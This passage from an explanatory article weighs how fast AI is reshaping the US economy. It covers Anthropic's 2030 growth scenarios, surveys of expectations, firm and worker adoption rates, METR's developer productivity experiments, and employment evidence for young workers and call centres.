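In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents a model that allows for most of these possibilities. The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks and has three scenarios for the United States in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. In the extreme one, it does nearly all knowledge work by itself, and growth reaches 15% a year. The last column of the table shows GDP multiplied by labour's share of income.

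| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Gain from AI | Labour's share | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

Labour's share of income is about 60% today. In the extreme scenario, the country produces $10 trillion more than in the modest one, but workers as a group receive none of the extra. Knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10%, while other workers earn more. Nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). These figures give a rough idea of the scale of the problem Schrittwieser raised when he said policy would have to spread the gains.

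Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. The model leaves out recessions, government policy and the possibility that unemployed people stop buying things, so the extreme scenario may overstate output. Chad Jones, who co-wrote the cautious paper on weak links, also helped build this model. The models he has worked on can produce very slow or very fast growth, depending largely on how quickly automation spreads.

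Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, holds a view close to the economists' position. Nolan reports that he expects AI to improve very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume.

### Capability or its effects?

Anthropic also tried to find out what people disagree about by putting largely the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups differ widely over capability: 91% of staff, but only 39% of the public, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But the two groups link AI to unemployment in much the same way. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect more unemployment.

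The researchers then entered each person's answers into the economic model. The median answers implied growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of that gap. Among staff, 59% say AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

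This fits Moll's explanation well, since the model that turns the survey answers into growth figures extends the unusually large savings of Anthropic's staff to the whole economy. But it also fits the view that Anthropic's staff are early and other workers will save as much once they have better tools and more practice. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it asked each group mainly about its own work.

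Anthropic did not survey economists as a group either. Economists seem to disagree with the labs more about how quickly the time AI saves will reach the rest of the economy, whereas staff and the public disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save. The public's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the 2.5% a year that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast through 2030. The figures cover different periods, but the public is hardly more optimistic about AI than economists who put a 61% chance on agents doing days of skilled work. Much of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's model, which turns moderate expectations about AI into more growth than most economists expect.

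## What adoption and employment data show

Schrittwieser gave no number for "widespread integration", so anyone who checks his claim has to choose one, usually an adoption rate (the share of firms or workers that use AI). The newest American figures range from 25% to 57% because they cover different groups and set different thresholds for use.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The 57% comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses. Ramp counts a customer as an adopter if the customer paid for any AI product during the month. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that adoption by this measure reached 56.8% in October 2026, up one percentage point in a month. A year earlier, Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gave 44.8%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Ramp changed its method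 in June 2026. Ramp also revises its figures for recent months, so a half-point change in one month means little. For example, TechInformed reported 56% for July, but the gains Ramp has published since imply about 55% for August.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers a much broader group. It represents all American businesses with employees except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). A firm counts as a user if it says it used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the survey's series, in which the share of users rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and stood at 25.0% on 1 November.

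The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about businesses' AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and broadening the wording raised the share answering yes from about 10% to 18%. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Afterwards 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name confused them, and the share answering yes has barely changed.

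Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, survey workers instead of firms. They count any American aged 18 to 64 who says they use generative AI for their job, however rarely. The share rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. A smaller dip in late 2024 reversed within months, so this one may be noise.

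Executives report the most AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The Atlanta Fed estimated that 78% of the American labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI, according to TechInformed's report on a Federal Reserve staff note. The 78% includes employees who don't use AI themselves but work at a firm that does.

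| Source | Group | What counts as use | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp (Kharazian) | Ramp's US business customers | Any payment for AI in the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Census survey (Kent Applied) | US employers except farms | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| Worker survey (Harvard University) | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Any use for the job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
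| Executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |

Firm size explains much of the gap. If a company with 250 employees uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 74% of the workers are at a firm that does. In the Census survey, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 paper based on the same survey, weighting firms by employment raised the rate from 18% to 32%.

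Survey results also depend on who answers. A manager filling in a government form may not know that staff paste documents into a free chatbot. Ramp's records miss free use too. Kharazian, in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, gives the example of Google's Gemini, which many firms get at no extra charge with their office software. But Ramp's records can also overstate adoption, because they include subscriptions that nobody opens and because firms that choose a modern expenses platform probably buy other new software early too.

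Changes in the pace of adoption are better evidence of a "pivotal" year than its level. Worker adoption rose by four points between August 2024 and August 2025, and by three points in the following year. Adoption among Ramp's customers nearly doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, when it reached 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), but it rose only about six points in the next seven months. Only the Census series sped up, rising 2.5 points in the five months to mid-April 2026 and 4.8 points in the next five and a half months. The most likely explanation is that Ramp's customers started early and ordinary firms are now following. AI use is therefore spreading steadily, but more slowly than capability is growing. The share of firms using AI grew by about two-fifths in a year when the longest time horizons grew roughly eightfold.

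### Paying for a tool or delegating a day's work

Spending distinguishes heavy users of AI from light ones better than adoption rates do, because a firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm whose agents write most of its software both count as adopters. Among Ramp's customers, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the typical $20 price of an individual chatbot subscription. The top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee that month, about 625 times as much. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

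Spending is an increasingly poor guide to use, though. Payments for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, grew by about 2% or less in October, while the average price of a token fell 21%. These figures imply that token use grew by more than a quarter that month. Some of that growth may come from models using more tokens on the same task, so the amount of work they did may have grown by less.

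Workers use AI in many occupations, but most do not use it for any given task. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on nearly 14,000 workers, who said which of their occupation's main tasks they do and which of those AI regularly helps with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But for fewer than 3% of tasks, a majority of the people who do the task use AI for it. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents for technical information.

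Medicine fits the economists' argument about liability. In early October, 27.6% of healthcare and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than average, but the Census survey would count a clinic as a user even if it only used a chatbot to draft its newsletter. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, while a standard measure of their "exposure" to it predicts 61%. The St. Louis Fed researchers found the same shortfall for prescribing treatments.

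None of these surveys measures delegation directly. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer by classifying conversations with Claude by how much the user hands over. In its September 2025 edition, 39% of chats were "directive", meaning the user gave Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed an automation pattern. These are shares of conversations rather than of working time, and a whole task might be one email. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the St. Louis Fed article, write that chat-log classifications tend to use generic activities that span many occupations.

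Ramp's newest evidence gives less support to the idea that AI agents are working autonomously. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of token use. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

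The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. If an employee delegates a full day's work on Tuesday morning, the agent may finish before lunch, so the task wouldn't add to weekend use. The weekend share can also fall while weekend use grows, if weekday use grows faster. The figures rule out a large shift to agents that run continuously, but they don't show whether employees check every step or read only the result.

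### Software developers

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in software. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software.

It is hard to establish how much faster AI makes developers. In an early 2025 experiment, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

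METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its February 2026 update (METR, 2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study and by 4% among the 47 new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate extends from a large time saving to tasks taking 9% longer. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pools the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

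METR considers its results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task like this, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. But if the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is zero. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people, and had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while an agent ran.

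The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than METR measured, but the experiment isn't enough to tell how much larger. There are hints from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Anthropic's staff are not typical developers.

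### Other office work and national productivity

Savings are much smaller outside software. In August 2026 American workers spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of all hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. If the whole saving came from the hours in which they used AI, they did the assisted work about 1.4 times as fast as they would have without it, whereas Schrittwieser spoke of a factor of ten.

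Workers made these estimates themselves, and the METR developers' mistake shows how wrong such estimates can be. They could also be too low for the economy as a whole, because when an AI agent answers customer service calls on its own, no worker is there to report the hours saved.

A gain of this size would be hard to detect in national productivity statistics. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the hours saved at 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Even if workers turned every saved minute into extra output, the increase between those quarters would add only about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Quarterly growth often swings by several points at an annual rate, and statisticians revise it for years afterwards, so a single quarter's growth can't show whether AI is working.

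A survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues suggests an effect of similar size. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, they use AI themselves for only about 1.5 hours a week. They predict an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

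The best-known evidence that AI is already causing job losses is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

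The 13% comes from comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of a company losing customers and cutting all jobs equally, but not the effect of anything that hits young programmers harder than, say, young maintenance staff at the same company. Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, and junior programmers bore much of the cutback. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding technology firms. That makes the cutback a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because banks and retailers hire programmers too.

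The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. The decline begins around the release of ChatGPT, yet in September 2023 only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Exposure scores are also an imperfect measure of actual AI use. The St. Louis Fed researchers found that some of them explain roughly half of the variation in use between occupations. Such errors usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but they make it harder to tell whether AI or something else these occupations have in common caused the decline.

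Other researchers have found little evidence of wider effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched data on workers' chatbot use with official records and found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero.

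These findings can all be right. If young workers in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, and 13% of them lost their jobs and found no others, the national unemployment rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. The US rate rose by about one point between April 2023 and the end of 2025, but most of that increase had come by the summer of 2024, when few firms used AI. The unemployment rate would show mass displacement, but it is far too coarse to show that a firm has stopped hiring graduates.

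### Hiring at firms that use AI, and call centres

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI changed their employment in the past six months. In the survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had raised their employment, 2.0% said AI had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were much the same two years earlier. These percentages don't show how many jobs were gained or lost, because a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a café that cuts one. A manager may also answer "no change" without knowing how many people the firm would have hired if AI did not exist.

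Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, combined Ramp's payment records with workforce data from Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 American firms, and found that employment grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI, including in entry-level jobs. This fits Schrittwieser's view that people and AI are complements, but AI may not have caused the growth. Start-ups that have just raised money, for example, tend to buy software and hire staff in the same months. Even if AI did cause the hiring, total employment could fall, because a firm that adopts AI and hires ten people may win customers from a competitor that then dismisses 15.

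Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because AI can do much of the work by itself. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Moving jobs between countries can't alone explain a global decline. But customers have also been moving to apps and websites for years, and a fall of about 2% a year is modest for an occupation that many people expected AI to replace first. Staff turnover is high, so employers can reduce their workforce by not replacing people who leave.

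Ramp's spending data suggest that AI may explain the next part of this decline better than it explains the early part. Customer support teams accounted for 0.8% of Ramp customers' classified AI spending in June 2026 and 13.3% in October. The data cover American firms on one payment platform, which are a small part of a global industry, and some support teams used AI earlier through software that Ramp would classify differently. Still, if AI is replacing call-centre staff on a large scale, employment should fall noticeably faster in 2027 than it has so far.

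### Which kind of integration?

Large companies in information, professional services and finance come closest to what Schrittwieser predicted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that by early 2026, 50% to 60% of the largest firms in these sectors used AI. But 57% of all firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. If "widespread integration" means that AI has become an ordinary tool in office work, it is well advanced at these large companies but still a minority practice among American firms overall.

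If the phrase means that firms routinely give agents a day's work, software is the only field with substantial evidence for it, and most of that evidence measures code written and money spent rather than the value of the work. Employment data do not yet show a break in 2026. They are consistent with AI having reduced hiring of young people in a few occupations, and also with AI having had almost no effect on jobs.
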